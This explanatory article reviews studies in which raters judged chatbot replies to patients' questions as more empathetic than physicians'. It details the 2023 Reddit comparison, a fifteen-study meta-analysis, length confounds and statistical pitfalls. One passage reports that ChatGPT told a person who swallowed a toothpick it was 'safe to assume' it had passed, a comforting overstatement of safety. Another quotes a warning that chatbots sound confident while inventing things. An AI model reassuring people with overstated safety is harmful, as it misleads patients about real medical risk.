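# Studies that rate chatbot replies as more empathetic than those of human professionals

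## How empathy in written replies is rated

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask them questions they might otherwise take to a doctor or counsellor. Since 2023, researchers have compared chatbots' written answers with those of professionals, and empathy is one of the qualities they score. In most of these comparisons, readers rated the chatbot's answers as more empathetic. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) searched for such studies in health care up to November 2024 and found fifteen. Fourteen of them tested OpenAI's GPT models, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The evidence therefore concerns short written replies from models of 2022 to 2024, which newer systems have since replaced.

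What a high mark for empathy means depends a good deal on who gave it and what exactly they had to score.

### What the word covers

Psychologists use "empathy" for several things that often occur together but can occur separately. One is understanding what another person feels and why. Another is sharing the feeling, as when someone else's fear or sadness makes a person feel something similar. *Neurophysiological Effects of Trait Empathy in Music Listening* calls the first cognitive empathy and the second emotional empathy, which it describes as often unconscious.

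Caring about a person is different from understanding or sharing their feelings. Davis (1980), who built a widely used empathy questionnaire, called it empathic concern, meaning warmth, compassion and concern for others. He distinguished it from personal distress, the anxiety that another person's trouble can cause in an onlooker. A hospital visitor who faints at the sight of a wound shares the patient's distress but doesn't help the patient. An experienced nurse may feel no fear and still go to a lot of trouble for the patient. A confidence trickster needs to understand other people's feelings very well, but doesn't have to care about them.

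Writers on medicine often add a behavioural component. In *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (2018), Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues say this component includes the ability to communicate one's understanding to reassure and comfort the other person. Someone reading a written reply can directly see only this communication.

Expressed empathy is wording in a reply that acknowledges, validates or responds to a person's feelings. For example, "That sounds frightening, and it makes sense that you are worried" expresses empathy whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. In one of the fifteen health-care studies, coders counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in transcripts.

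Nearly all the other studies measure perceived empathy, which is how empathetic a reader judges the reply to be. That judgment depends on the reader as well as the text, and readers define empathy differently. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) cite earlier research finding that lay people are more likely to define a clinician's empathy by the overall quality of the relationship, while physicians put relatively more weight on their own emotional experience.

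Dispositional empathy, also called trait empathy, is a writer's lasting tendency to understand others' feelings and to care about and act on them. Readers can't simply infer it from the wording of a reply, because a kind doctor at the end of a night shift can write curtly and a form letter can contain warm condolences.

### The usual study

Most of the studies use a procedure similar to that of a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians on Reddit. The researchers first collect questions that real people have asked. Seven of the fifteen studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues took these from old emails and message logs in medical records, and six from Reddit or other public forums. The researchers pair each question with a human answer, often one that a doctor already posted on the forum or a nurse sent through the clinic's message system. If there isn't one, they can ask professionals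 to write it. They then give the chatbot the same question, usually without telling it to be empathetic, and keep its reply.

Next, the researchers delete anything that reveals who wrote a reply, such as a signature or a chatbot's statement that it is an AI. Raters read the question and score both replies, typically for empathy and quality of information. The researchers then compare the average score of the human replies with that of the chatbot replies. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall instead showed each participant only one question and one reply, so they compared scores from different groups of readers.

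A rating is blind when the rater scores a reply without being told whether a human or an AI wrote it. Fourteen of the fifteen health-care studies used blind ratings, and the other did not mention blinding. Blind raters can still guess whether a reply came from a human or an AI.

The label effect is the change in a text's ratings when readers are told that an AI, rather than a human, wrote it. Researchers measure it by keeping the wording the same and changing only the stated author, who may not be the real one.

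Raters judge replies out of context. In only two of the fifteen studies were the professionals answering their own patients, with access to their records and earlier exchanges; the rest assessed one-off exchanges. Raters also don't consider tone of voice or gesture. Even in a study where patients asked their questions aloud and heard the answers, the raters scored a written transcript.

### Who does the rating

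A third-party rater judges a reply written to someone else. The recipient is the person whose message or problem the reply answers. Howcroft and colleagues found that every rater in the fifteen studies was a third party.

Many of these raters were clinicians, who can also judge the medical content. Others were lay people or students. Researchers often ask lay raters to put themselves in the patient's place. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, for example, told their participants to rate the response "as if you were the real patient asking the question". Researchers in medical communication call these raters analogue patients. Some have more in common with the real patient than others do. In one of the fifteen studies, people with multiple sclerosis rated answers to emails from other patients with the disease.

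Most of the evidence on whether stand-ins judge as real patients would comes from filmed consultations. *The Validity of Using Analogue Patients in Practitioner–Patient Communication Research* (van Vliet, van der Wall and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 34 studies in which stand-ins, called analogue patients, watched such films, and concluded that their perceptions largely overlap with those of real patients. Both groups tend, for example, to prefer a doctor who centres the conversation on the patient. But this conclusion rests mostly on comparing the findings of separate studies. Only two of the 34 tested whether viewers' impressions of a clinician's nonverbal behaviour were related to the satisfaction of the patients in the films, and only one found a relation.

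*Can naive viewers put themselves in the patients' shoes?* (Blanch-Hartigan, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports a more direct test. Viewers rated their satisfaction on the same scale the real patients had used. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among patients who were less than perfectly satisfied, it was 0.65.

The way real patients use such scales plausibly explains the jump. According to van Vliet and colleagues, the patients in that study gave an average of 5.8 out of 6, and the viewers 4.0. Patients may feel dependent on their doctor, or may give the answer that seems polite, and when almost everyone gives top marks there is little variation for anyone else's ratings to match. So a stranger's score is a poor guide to how high a score the recipient would give, even if the two might agree on which of two doctors did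 better. All of this concerns video, and much of it concerns satisfaction rather than empathy. Visser (2016) adds that the earlier validation research did not separate analogue patients who had been ill from those who were healthy.

The evidence on clinicians is thinner and less encouraging. Bernardo and colleagues had 51 Brazilian physicians and 945 of their patients rate the physicians' empathy. The correlation between the physicians' total on one standard self-report questionnaire and their patients' ratings on the CARE scale was 0.01. A second Brazilian study, *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy*, also found no correlation between the total scores, with 86 physicians in training and 566 patients. People may well be worse at judging their own empathy than at judging a stranger's reply to another stranger. Still,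 these results are a reason not to assume that clinicians know what patients perceive. None of this work compared a recipient's view of a written reply with a third party's view of the same reply.

### One question, ten questions, or a questionnaire about oneself

The chatbot studies most commonly measure empathy with a single-item scale, which is one question with answers from 1 ("not empathetic") to 5 ("very empathetic") or similar. Eight of the fifteen health-care studies used this kind of scale, and three more used a single item with a different range, such as 0 to 10.

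The wording of the rating question differs between studies. Some raters scored "the empathy or bedside manner provided", others how "empathetic or friendly" a reply was, and others its compassion. In a study of mental-health questions, raters scored empathic concern. A reply can be friendly and still miss what the person was worried about, so these ratings don't all measure the same thing. One group of researchers asked for separate scores for cognitive and emotional empathy, which a single item combines into one score.

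Researchers validate a scale by gathering evidence that it measures what they want it to measure, for instance by checking its scores against established instruments. Howcroft and colleagues found that fourteen of the fifteen studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods, and only three reported any test of reliability, or how consistent the scores are. A reader who gives one reply a 5 and the other a 2 has still noticed some difference between them, but it is harder to tell what that difference is. It could be the warmth of the reply or just its politeness.

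The fifteenth study used the CARE (Consultation and Relational Empathy) scale, on which patients answer ten items about a clinician after a consultation, giving a total score from 10 to 50. The scale's developers wanted a measure that would make sense to patients of any social background. They tested successive versions in general practices in richer and poorer areas, interviewed 43 patients about the items, and found that scores on the final version correlated at 0.85 and 0.84 with two older measures of empathy.

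The original tests validated the scale for consultations, as rated by the patients who attended them. They do not cover its use in the chatbot study, where raters judged written answers to questions they had not asked and had no consultation to look back on. Validated patient scales also do not all measure exactly the same thing. When Bernardo and colleagues gave patients both CARE and another questionnaire about their physician's empathy, the two correlated at only 0.56.

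Self-report questionnaires of trait empathy measure the empathy of the person who fills them in. Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index has 28 statements, and respondents mark how well each describes them on a five-point scale. Seven statements measure perspective taking, the habit of seeing things from other people's point of view. Another seven measure empathic concern, such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" (Eckerd College, *Interpersonal Reactivity Index*). The other fourteen cover personal distress and fantasy, a tendency to identify with characters in films and novels.

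The index has a fairly good record as a measure of how people describe themselves. *What Do You Have in Mind?*, a review of such instruments, reports high internal consistency (0.85 out of a maximum of 1) and similar scores when people take it twice, though some researchers doubt whether the distress and fantasy items measure empathy at all. Scores on the index are less closely related to how people behave. *Empathy among Medical Students* used the index and cautioned that a high empathic disposition does not ensure empathic behaviour. In the study by Bernardo and colleagues, physicians' perspective-taking scores had almost no correlation (−0.09) with their patients' CARE ratings.

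Nobody can use the index to score a reply, because its statements describe a person's habits and feelings in everyday life. It was never meant for isolated written text. CARE has not been validated for such text, and most of the single items have not been validated at all.

### The standardized mean difference

Because some studies score empathy from 1 to 5 and others from 0 to 10, nobody can average their raw results. Researchers who want to combine them convert each result into a standardized mean difference (SMD), the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings:

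SMD = (average for chatbot − average for humans) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical rating falls from the average. Suppose raters give a chatbot's replies an average of 3.9 out of 5 and the doctors' replies 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The gap is 0.6 points, so the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. A positive value here means the chatbot scored higher.

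Ruben and colleagues use the customary benchmarks for Cohen's *d*, a common form of the SMD: 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 or more large. These benchmarks apply to the size of a difference relative to the spread of the ratings. If the ratings in the example had clustered more tightly, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the same 0.6-point difference would have given an SMD of 1.5. That is very large by the benchmarks, even though 0.6 points is little more than half a step on the five-point scale.

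## The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and physicians on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, April 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could match physicians in the quality and empathy of its answers to patients. Patients' electronic messages to clinicians had increased sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Ayers and colleagues thought a chatbot might draft answers for clinicians to edit. Most later comparisons use a similar procedure.

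### How the study worked

Ayers and colleagues used posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum with about 474,000 members. Anyone can post a medical question there, and health professionals answer as volunteers after the moderators have checked their credentials. Messages from a real clinic would have suited the study best, but ChatGPT did not comply with US medical privacy rules at the time, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions.

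The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with a question and a verified physician's answer. The questions averaged 180 words. In 13 exchanges the physician had replied twice, and the researchers kept only the first reply. On 22 and 23 December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted the full text of each question into a new session, which ran GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

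Five licensed health professionals, four physicians and a nurse practitioner, evaluated the replies. Three of them judged each pair, for a total of 585 evaluations. Each evaluator read the question and then both replies, in random order and without knowing who or what had written them. The evaluator chose the better reply, then rated each one's quality of information from "very poor" to "very good" and "the empathy or bedside manner provided" from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale of 1 to 5 and averaged the three evaluators' scores for each reply.

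### What the evaluators preferred

Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. Its empathy ratings averaged 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the physicians. The gap in quality ratings was smaller, with averages of 4.13 for ChatGPT and 3.26 for the physicians. ChatGPT's replies were also longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52.

Ayers and colleagues counted the replies with an average empathy rating of 4 ("empathetic") or higher. ChatGPT had 88 such replies out of 195 (45.1%), and the physicians had 9 out of 195 (4.6%).

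These differences are large. The published confidence intervals imply a standardized mean difference of about 1.9 for empathy, more than twice the usual benchmark for a large difference, although averaging three ratings per reply narrows the spread and so inflates this figure somewhat. The random choice of questions can't plausibly explain a gap this large, but the evaluators' tastes might. The same five people made all 585 judgments, and the confidence intervals don't show how five others would have rated the replies.

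The order of the tasks may also have widened the gap. Evaluators chose the better reply before rating quality and empathy, so they may have been inclined to give their choice higher scores on both. Quality and empathy scores tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.59 for the physicians' replies and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. These correlations don't prove that the first choice affected the scores, because a careful answer can be both more useful and kinder.

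### The bleach question

Ayers and colleagues print six of the pairs with their scores. In one, a person whose eye was irritated and dry after being splashed with bleach asked about the risk of going blind.

The physician answered in 29 words, beginning with "Sounds like you will be fine". The physician advised flushing the eye after contact with any chemical and gave Poison Control's phone number. On average, the evaluators rated the reply 3.33 for quality and 2.33 for empathy.

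ChatGPT's reply is about 215 words long. It begins "I'm sorry to hear that you got bleach splashed in your eye" and then tells the user to hold the eye open and rinse it with a gentle stream of water, from the inner corner to the outer one, for at least 15 minutes. It lists the symptoms that would require seeing a doctor and suggests artificial tears to keep the eye "moist and comfortable". Only the last sentence answers the question directly, with "It is unlikely that you will go blind". All three evaluators preferred this reply. They gave it an average of 4.00 for quality and 4.67 for empathy (two 5s and a 4).

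The apology at the start is the most likely reason for the high empathy mark, since no other sentence expresses sympathy. The closing sentence probably helped too, because it mentions the person's fear. "You will be fine" is also reassuring, and quicker to read, but it could answer almost any question. The evaluators were marking "bedside manner" along with empathy, so they may have given credit for the rinsing instructions, because a doctor who explains how to hold the eye open seems to be making an effort for the patient.

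This explanation is partly guesswork, because nobody rated individual sentences, and other pairs of replies complicate it. In one pair, the person had run into a metal bar and had a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck. ChatGPT's reply gave warnings, a list of symptoms and advice to rest. It had no sentence about the person's feelings, but still averaged 4.67 for empathy. The physician's reply, a bare list of danger signs, averaged only 2.33 for empathy. It scored higher than ChatGPT's for quality (4.67 against 4.33), but all three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply.

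ChatGPT did much worse with a person who had noticed blood after going to the toilet and had a painful swelling, averaging 2.00 for empathy. Its reply starts by calling such symptoms "not normal" and mentions anal cancer among the possible causes. At about 245 words, it was longer than the reply about bleach, so a long answer from the chatbot did not automatically earn a high mark. The physician's 17-word reply to the same person scored even lower, at 1.33.

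### "9.8 times" and "41% less"

According to the Qualcomm Institute's press release, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, the rate of "empathetic or very empathetic" replies was 9.8 times higher for ChatGPT than for physicians. The trade site TechTarget changed this to a claim that chatbots were "almost 10 times more empathetic" than clinicians.

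The 9.8 ratio is 45.1% divided by 4.6%, the shares of chatbot and physician replies whose average empathy rating was at least 4. It doesn't reflect how far the other replies fell short, so a reply with an average of 3.67 counts the same as one with an average of 1. A few ratings could also change the ratio considerably, because only nine physician replies reached 4. If five more had, the ratio would have dropped to about 6.

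The ratio depends heavily on the cut-off. Ayers and colleagues also report that 14.9% of ChatGPT's replies and 80.5% of the physicians' averaged below 3. The rest averaged 3 ("moderately empathetic") or more, so at that cut-off the ratio is 4.4. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the same ratings.

| Way of comparing the empathy marks | ChatGPT | Physicians | Larger figure ÷ smaller |
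|---|---|---|---|
| Replies averaging 4 or more | 45.1% | 4.6% | 9.8 |
| Replies averaging 3 or more | 85.1% | 19.5% | 4.4 |
| Replies averaging below 3 | 14.9% | 80.5% | 5.4 |
| Average mark, answers numbered 1 to 5 | 3.65 | 2.15 | 1.7 |
| Average mark, answers numbered 0 to 4 | 2.65 | 1.15 | 2.3 |

The last two rows show the problem with another figure from the paper, that physicians' replies were "41% less empathetic". Ayers and colleagues calculated it by dividing the gap of 1.50 by ChatGPT's score of 3.65. Such percentages make sense for money or weight, where zero means none, but the lowest answer on this scale, "not empathetic", counts as 1. If the researchers had numbered the five answers from 0 to 4, the same ratings would have made the physicians' replies 57% less empathetic. It is safer to report the gap as 1.5 points on a five-point scale, which is the same under either numbering.

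The paper's wording slightly favors the chatbot in places. Ayers and colleagues equate its average rating of 3.65 with "empathetic", but on their scale 4 means "empathetic" and 3 means "moderately empathetic". More than half of the chatbot's replies scored below 4. They also call replies that averaged below 3 "less than slightly empathetic", although "slightly empathetic" is 2 on the scale.

### How much of it was length

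A reply four times as long has more room for sympathy, explanation and advice on what to do next. Critics raised this on the day of publication in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, a collection of academics' comments. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at the University of Edinburgh, objected that without a control for length, nobody could know whether the evaluators had judged style or content.

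Ayers and colleagues partly checked for the effect of length by looking separately at the questions that physicians had answered at greater length. Evaluators preferred ChatGPT 78.6% of the time across all pairs. This fell to 71.4% where the physician's reply was longer than the median, and to 62.0% for the longest quarter of physicians' replies (confidence interval 54.0% to 69.3%). The longer physician replies also scored higher for empathy and quality, though still significantly below ChatGPT's.

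The chatbot's lead shrank as the physicians wrote more, but it did not disappear. The check can't show whether it would have disappeared at equal length, because the physicians' longest replies were still shorter on average than ChatGPT's. The longest quarter of physicians' replies began at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's replies had at least 168. Ayers and colleagues don't give the average length within that longest quarter, but it can't have been more than about 175 words, or the physicians' overall average would have been higher than 52. It was probably well below ChatGPT's average of 211.

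The fall from 78.6% to 62.0% does not isolate the effect of length. Physicians who write more may also care more about the person asking, or they may be answering questions that need more explanation. Either could raise their ratings regardless of word count. These data are therefore not enough to support Quartz's (2026) claim that the chatbot's advantage "came from the length of its responses".

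A study of cancer questions from the same forum came closer to a fair test. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, took 200 questions that verified physicians had answered in an average of 125 words. They gave each question to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude with an instruction to keep to about that length. Six cancer and palliative-care specialists then rated the replies blind, three to each reply. The results for empathy were:

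| Author of reply | Average words | Average empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

Claude regularly exceeded the length limit, so its score is still confounded by length. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not write significantly more than the physicians and still led by 0.74 and 0.85 points, which is good evidence that length was not the whole explanation in 2023. Their lead is only about half the 1.5 points that Ayers and colleagues found, but length may not explain the difference, because the questions, the raters and the labels on the scale also differed. Chen and colleagues also matched only the average length. The physicians' replies varied in length far more than the chatbots' did, so in many individual pairs one reply must still have been much longer than the other.

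### Evaluators who were also authors

All five evaluators in the 2023 study were co-authors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues list this as a limitation that could have biased the ratings, but add that the evaluators did not know who had written each reply and had not seen early results. A clinician's appraisal, JournalFeed's *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, called the use of co-authors "clear bias" even with blinding. One evaluator, Michael Hogarth, also disclosed that he advised a company that makes health-care chatbots.

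The evaluators may have been able to tell which replies came from ChatGPT. James Davenport, a professor of information technology at the University of Bath, told the Science Media Centre that length and style "surely made it obvious in practice". He is probably right about many of the pairs. Anyone who has used ChatGPT would know which reply was which when shown a two-line answer beside six tidy paragraphs, and these evaluators were working on a paper about it. Ayers and colleagues don't report asking them to guess. This doesn't show that they marked unfairly, but the blinding offers less protection than it would have if the replies had been similar in length and style.

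The evaluators did not separately check whether the replies were medically correct. In the version first published online, Ayers and colleagues wrote that the evaluators "did not assess the chatbot responses for accuracy or fabricated information". In the final version, they wrote that the evaluators had not assessed accuracy "independently and specifically" for either kind of reply, but had considered it when rating quality and choosing the better answer. The Qualcomm Institute's press release nevertheless quotes one evaluator, Jessica Kelley, praising ChatGPT's "nuanced and accurate information".

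Davenport found a possible error among the six printed pairs, in the replies to someone who had swallowed a toothpick. The physician wrote that "chances are" it had reached the intestines by now, and that the person should go to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed. ChatGPT wrote that without symptoms "it is safe to assume" that the toothpick had passed through the digestive system. Davenport judged the physician's statement more accurate. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's reply, which scored 4.67 for quality and 4.33 for empathy, against 3.33 and 2.00 for the physician's. Phrases such as "It's natural to be concerned" may have helped its empathy score. The example shows how a reply can be comforting because it overstates how safe the person is, but not how often this happened.

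Ayers and colleagues had not piloted or validated their two rating questions, and they suggested that later researchers split empathy into parts, such as showing that one has understood the patient. Chen and colleagues did something similar, asking raters to score cognitive and emotional empathy separately. The two scores were almost the same, with GPT-4 averaging 3.22 on both and the physicians 2.46 and 2.36. Either the replies showed both kinds of empathy about equally, or the raters based both scores on one general impression.

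### Volunteers answering strangers

Ayers and colleagues regarded the forum as their main limitation. A physician on r/AskDocs knows only what is in the post, with no medical record or past relationship with the person to draw on. Clinic messages are also often about other things, such as appointments, repeat prescriptions or a particular test result. According to the Qualcomm Institute's press release, team members felt that the exchanges reflected their clinical experience, but they offered no data to support this.

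In *Machine-Made Empathy?*, a letter published in the journal in September 2023, Vannacci, Bonaiuti and Ravaldi pointed out that the physicians wrote in the usual style of a social network, whereas ChatGPT used its standard conversational style. They suggested that telling ChatGPT to write like a Reddit user might have made the results more comparable. Davenport similarly noted that the physicians knew their answers were public and made no attempt to be empathetic in the six printed examples, while ChatGPT is built for a conversation with one person.

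The objection is strong if the question is how empathetic physicians can be, because terse answers from unpaid volunteers are poor evidence of that. It is weaker against the narrower finding that readers in December 2022 could get a warmer-sounding answer from ChatGPT than from this forum. Telling ChatGPT to imitate Reddit would also have removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure, which was how it answers when people simply ask it something. A fairer test would instead have asked physicians to write as they would to their own patients.

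Martin Lipsky, a physician, reviewed the study for a medical newsletter in *Artificial Intelligence Might Help Clinicians Answer Patient Questions*. He suspected that the questioners' anonymity also mattered, because an anonymous question may not evoke the empathy that a known patient's would. He said that he "chose to believe" physicians would do better than ChatGPT with patients they knew, but the study has no data that could test this.

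Vannacci and his co-authors also objected that a chatbot can learn to imitate empathetic replies from a vast number of examples without feeling or even understanding a patient's emotions. They called such models "syntactic engines", meaning that the models handle the form of language but not its meaning. That is a philosophical claim about the models of 2023, and the ratings neither support nor refute it, because the evaluators judged only the text of the replies. Ayers and colleagues concluded only that the chatbot had "generated quality and empathetic responses".

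The November 2023 issue carried another letter under the same title, by Cadiente, Chen and Pilkington (2023), and a reply from three of the study's authors, Ayers, Dredze and Smith (2023).

The journal also published an invited commentary alongside the study, in which Li, Kumar and Chen asked whether chatbots would be a fountain of creativity or a Pandora's box. According to Lipsky, they wondered what physician would turn down help with progress notes, insurance forms and messages. In an interview with Stanford Medicine, Jonathan Chen warned that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it "just makes stuff up", whereas a human doctor would admit to being unsure. He wanted researchers to study how using these systems affects patients and clinicians, instead of testing the systems alone.

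No patients rated the replies. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that patients may judge empathy differently from clinicians, and may react badly to a reply if they know an AI wrote it. Lantos mistakenly writes in *Empathy in the Age of AI* that patients saw the responses. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told the Science Media Centre that perceptions of empathy may vary considerably between groups of patients, and that any assessment should include vulnerable and minority patients. Other researchers later had lay readers rate 65 of the study's response pairs.

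## The meta-analysis of fifteen health-care comparisons

The physicians in the Reddit study were volunteers answering strangers, so the large gap it found might have been specific to that forum. Howcroft and colleagues looked for comparisons from other settings. They searched seven databases and three trial registers, screened 987 records and kept fifteen studies, all but one published in 2024. They included only studies that used real patients' questions. The humans in these studies included surgeons, neurologists, reception nurses and the officers who answer patients' complaints.

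In thirteen of the fifteen studies, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the humans. The other two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans. Howcroft and colleagues then combined the results of thirteen studies into one average in a meta-analysis, leaving out one of the dermatology studies and a study of cancer questions that had favoured the chatbots. The pooled standardised mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20, which is a large difference by the usual benchmarks.

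The table lists the thirteen results. The last column converts each SMD into the chance that a randomly chosen chatbot rating is higher than a randomly chosen human one, using a formula explained below.

| Questions about | Model | Raters | SMD (95% interval) | Chance chatbot rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | GPT-4 | Lay people, clinicians | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) | 93% |
| General health, Reddit | GPT-3.5 | Clinicians | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) | 91% |
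| General health, German website | GPT-4 | Patients, clinicians | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) | 85% |
| Laboratory results | GPT-4 | Clinicians | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) | 85% |
| Thyroid disease | GPT-4 | Patients, clinicians | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) | 84% |
| Mental health | GPT-4 | Psychology student, intern | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) | 75% |
| Breast reconstruction | GPT-4 | Medical students | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) | 72% |
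| Autism | GPT-4 | Clinicians | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) | 71% |
| Outpatient reception | GPT-3.5 | Lay people, clinicians | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) | 71% |
| Internal medicine | GPT-4 | Clinicians | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) | 63% |
| Lupus | GPT-4 | Patients, clinicians | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | GPT-3.5 | Patients | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 54% |
| Dermatology | GPT-3.5 | Lay people, clinicians | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) | 24% |

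The breast reconstruction and lupus studies are among the thirteen wins, even though their intervals include zero. The count uses the results each paper reported, which can come from one group of raters or combine several versions of a chatbot.

### An average of very different results

The results in the table differ far more than chance would explain. I-squared (I²), the share of the variation between results that comes from real differences between the studies, is 97%. When several trials give the same drug at the same dose to similar patients, their average estimates the effect of that drug. But these thirteen studies have no single true gap to estimate, because the questions, the humans, the raters and the scales all changed from one study to the next.

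Howcroft and colleagues therefore used a random-effects model, in which each study has its own true effect. The estimated average of those effects is 0.87, and the interval from 0.54 to 1.20 expresses the uncertainty about that average. The range in which the next study will probably fall is much wider, though the two are easy to confuse.

That wider range has to be calculated from the thirteen results themselves, because I² is a percentage and doesn't measure how many points apart the studies are. Applying the standard random-effects formula to the results reproduces both the 0.87 and the 97%, and gives a standard deviation of about 0.57 for the true effects. On that basis, the true effect in a new study of the same general kind would fall between about −0.4 and 2.2 in 95% of cases. This range is rough, because it assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and there are only thirteen of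 them. But it means that a hospital comparing a 2023 chatbot with its own staff could have found anything from a modest lead for the staff to a very large one for the chatbot.

Disagreement this large also affects how much weight each study gets. The multiple sclerosis study had 1,133 raters and gets about 9% of the weight, while the breast reconstruction study gets about 5% with only ten questions. The unweighted average of the thirteen SMDs is 0.89. The pooled figure therefore depends a good deal on which comparisons researchers happened to run.

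The results still vary when the studies are grouped by model. The nine GPT-4 studies average 1.03, with an I² of 87%. The four GPT-3.5 studies average 0.51, and their interval includes zero. These averages don't establish that GPT-4 wrote more empathetically, because the difference between the two groups was not significant (P = 0.16) and the GPT-4 studies also had different questions and raters. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same cancer questions and found them only 0.11 points apart on a five-point scale.

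### Where 73% and "two points" come from

Howcroft and colleagues write that their average is equivalent to a 73% likelihood of ChatGPT seeming more empathic than a human practitioner "in a head-to-head matchup", or a lead of roughly two points on a 10-point scale.

The 73% follows from the SMD in a few steps. Suppose the chatbot's ratings and the humans' ratings each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, *s*. Draw one rating at random from each group and subtract the human's from the chatbot's. Over many draws, the difference averages 0.87*s*. Its variance is the sum of the two variances, *s*² + *s*², so its standard deviation is *s*√2. The chatbot's rating is the higher one whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

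Φ(0.87 ÷ √2) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point a given number of standard deviations above the mean.

The 73% describes pairs of ratings, not the share of patients who prefer the chatbot or the share of doctors it outdoes. The formula also ignores ties, which are common when raters choose from five answers. Because the 73% comes from the pooled average, it hides the same disagreement between the individual studies, which range from 24% to 93%.

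An SMD of 0.87 equals two points on a scale from 1 to 10 only if the ratings have a standard deviation of about 2.3 (2 ÷ 0.87), which is a little high for these studies. In the breast reconstruction study, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10, which would make the lead about 1.7 points. Howcroft and colleagues also describe the gap as an absolute difference of about 20%, which depends on the same assumption. They say the size of the gap suggests potential clinical relevance but acknowledge that the effect on patients' health remains uncertain.

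### Four answers about multiple sclerosis

*ChatGPT vs. neurologists* (Maida, Moccia and colleagues, 2024) had the most raters and the smallest positive SMD. Its raters used the CARE scale, with one wording change to suit written answers.

Five neurologists listed fourteen common questions from patients' recent emails, and nineteen others chose the four they thought most common and relevant. Another five wrote the human answers together in online meetings. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, and five more neurologists checked its answers for medical errors and found none. In September 2023, 1,133 Italians with multiple sclerosis read both answers to each question without knowing who had written them.

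ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher on a scale that runs from 10 to 50. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 9, so the SMD is only 0.15. Almost all of the lead came from one question:

| Question | CARE, ChatGPT | CARE, neurologists | Preferred ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tired in summer | 34.2 | 28.9 | 69% |
| New lesion on a brain scan | 31.3 | 30.9 | 59% |
| Tired after walking: a relapse? | 32.4 | 31.6 | 39% |
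| Antibiotic for a urinary infection | 29.5 | 30.9 | 38% |

Without the question about summer, both sides average 31.1. The narrow confidence interval (0.07 to 0.23) is misleading because more than a thousand raters can measure the scores of eight texts precisely but can't show how ChatGPT would have done on a fifth question.

On the question about walking, readers gave ChatGPT's answer a slightly higher empathy score, but 61% of them preferred the neurologists' answer. Over all four questions, readers were almost equally satisfied with ChatGPT's and the neurologists' answers.

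The gap may have been so much smaller than on Reddit for several reasons. The neurologists wrote their answers jointly for a study, which must have taken more care than a quick forum post. The raters had the disease themselves, and they rated each reply on ten items instead of one. Maida and colleagues changed all of these things at once, so it is unclear from their result which mattered.

### Shorter replies and two languages

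*Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions* (Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues, 2024) offers a small test of whether reply length affects empathy ratings. Surgeons, advanced practice providers and two versions of ChatGPT answered ten questions from patients' messages. The researchers also asked ChatGPT for brief answers. Medical students rated the chatbot replies, full and brief together, at 2.9 out of 5 for empathy and the clinicians' at 2.0. According to Howcroft and colleagues' table, the brief replies alone did not differ significantly from the clinicians' (P = 0.125).

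With ten questions, a fairly large difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so this result doesn't show that brief replies were no better than the clinicians'. Chen and colleagues used twenty times as many questions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept a clear lead with replies of about the physicians' average length. Together, the two studies suggest that shortening a chatbot's replies makes them seem somewhat less empathetic but doesn't necessarily remove the lead.

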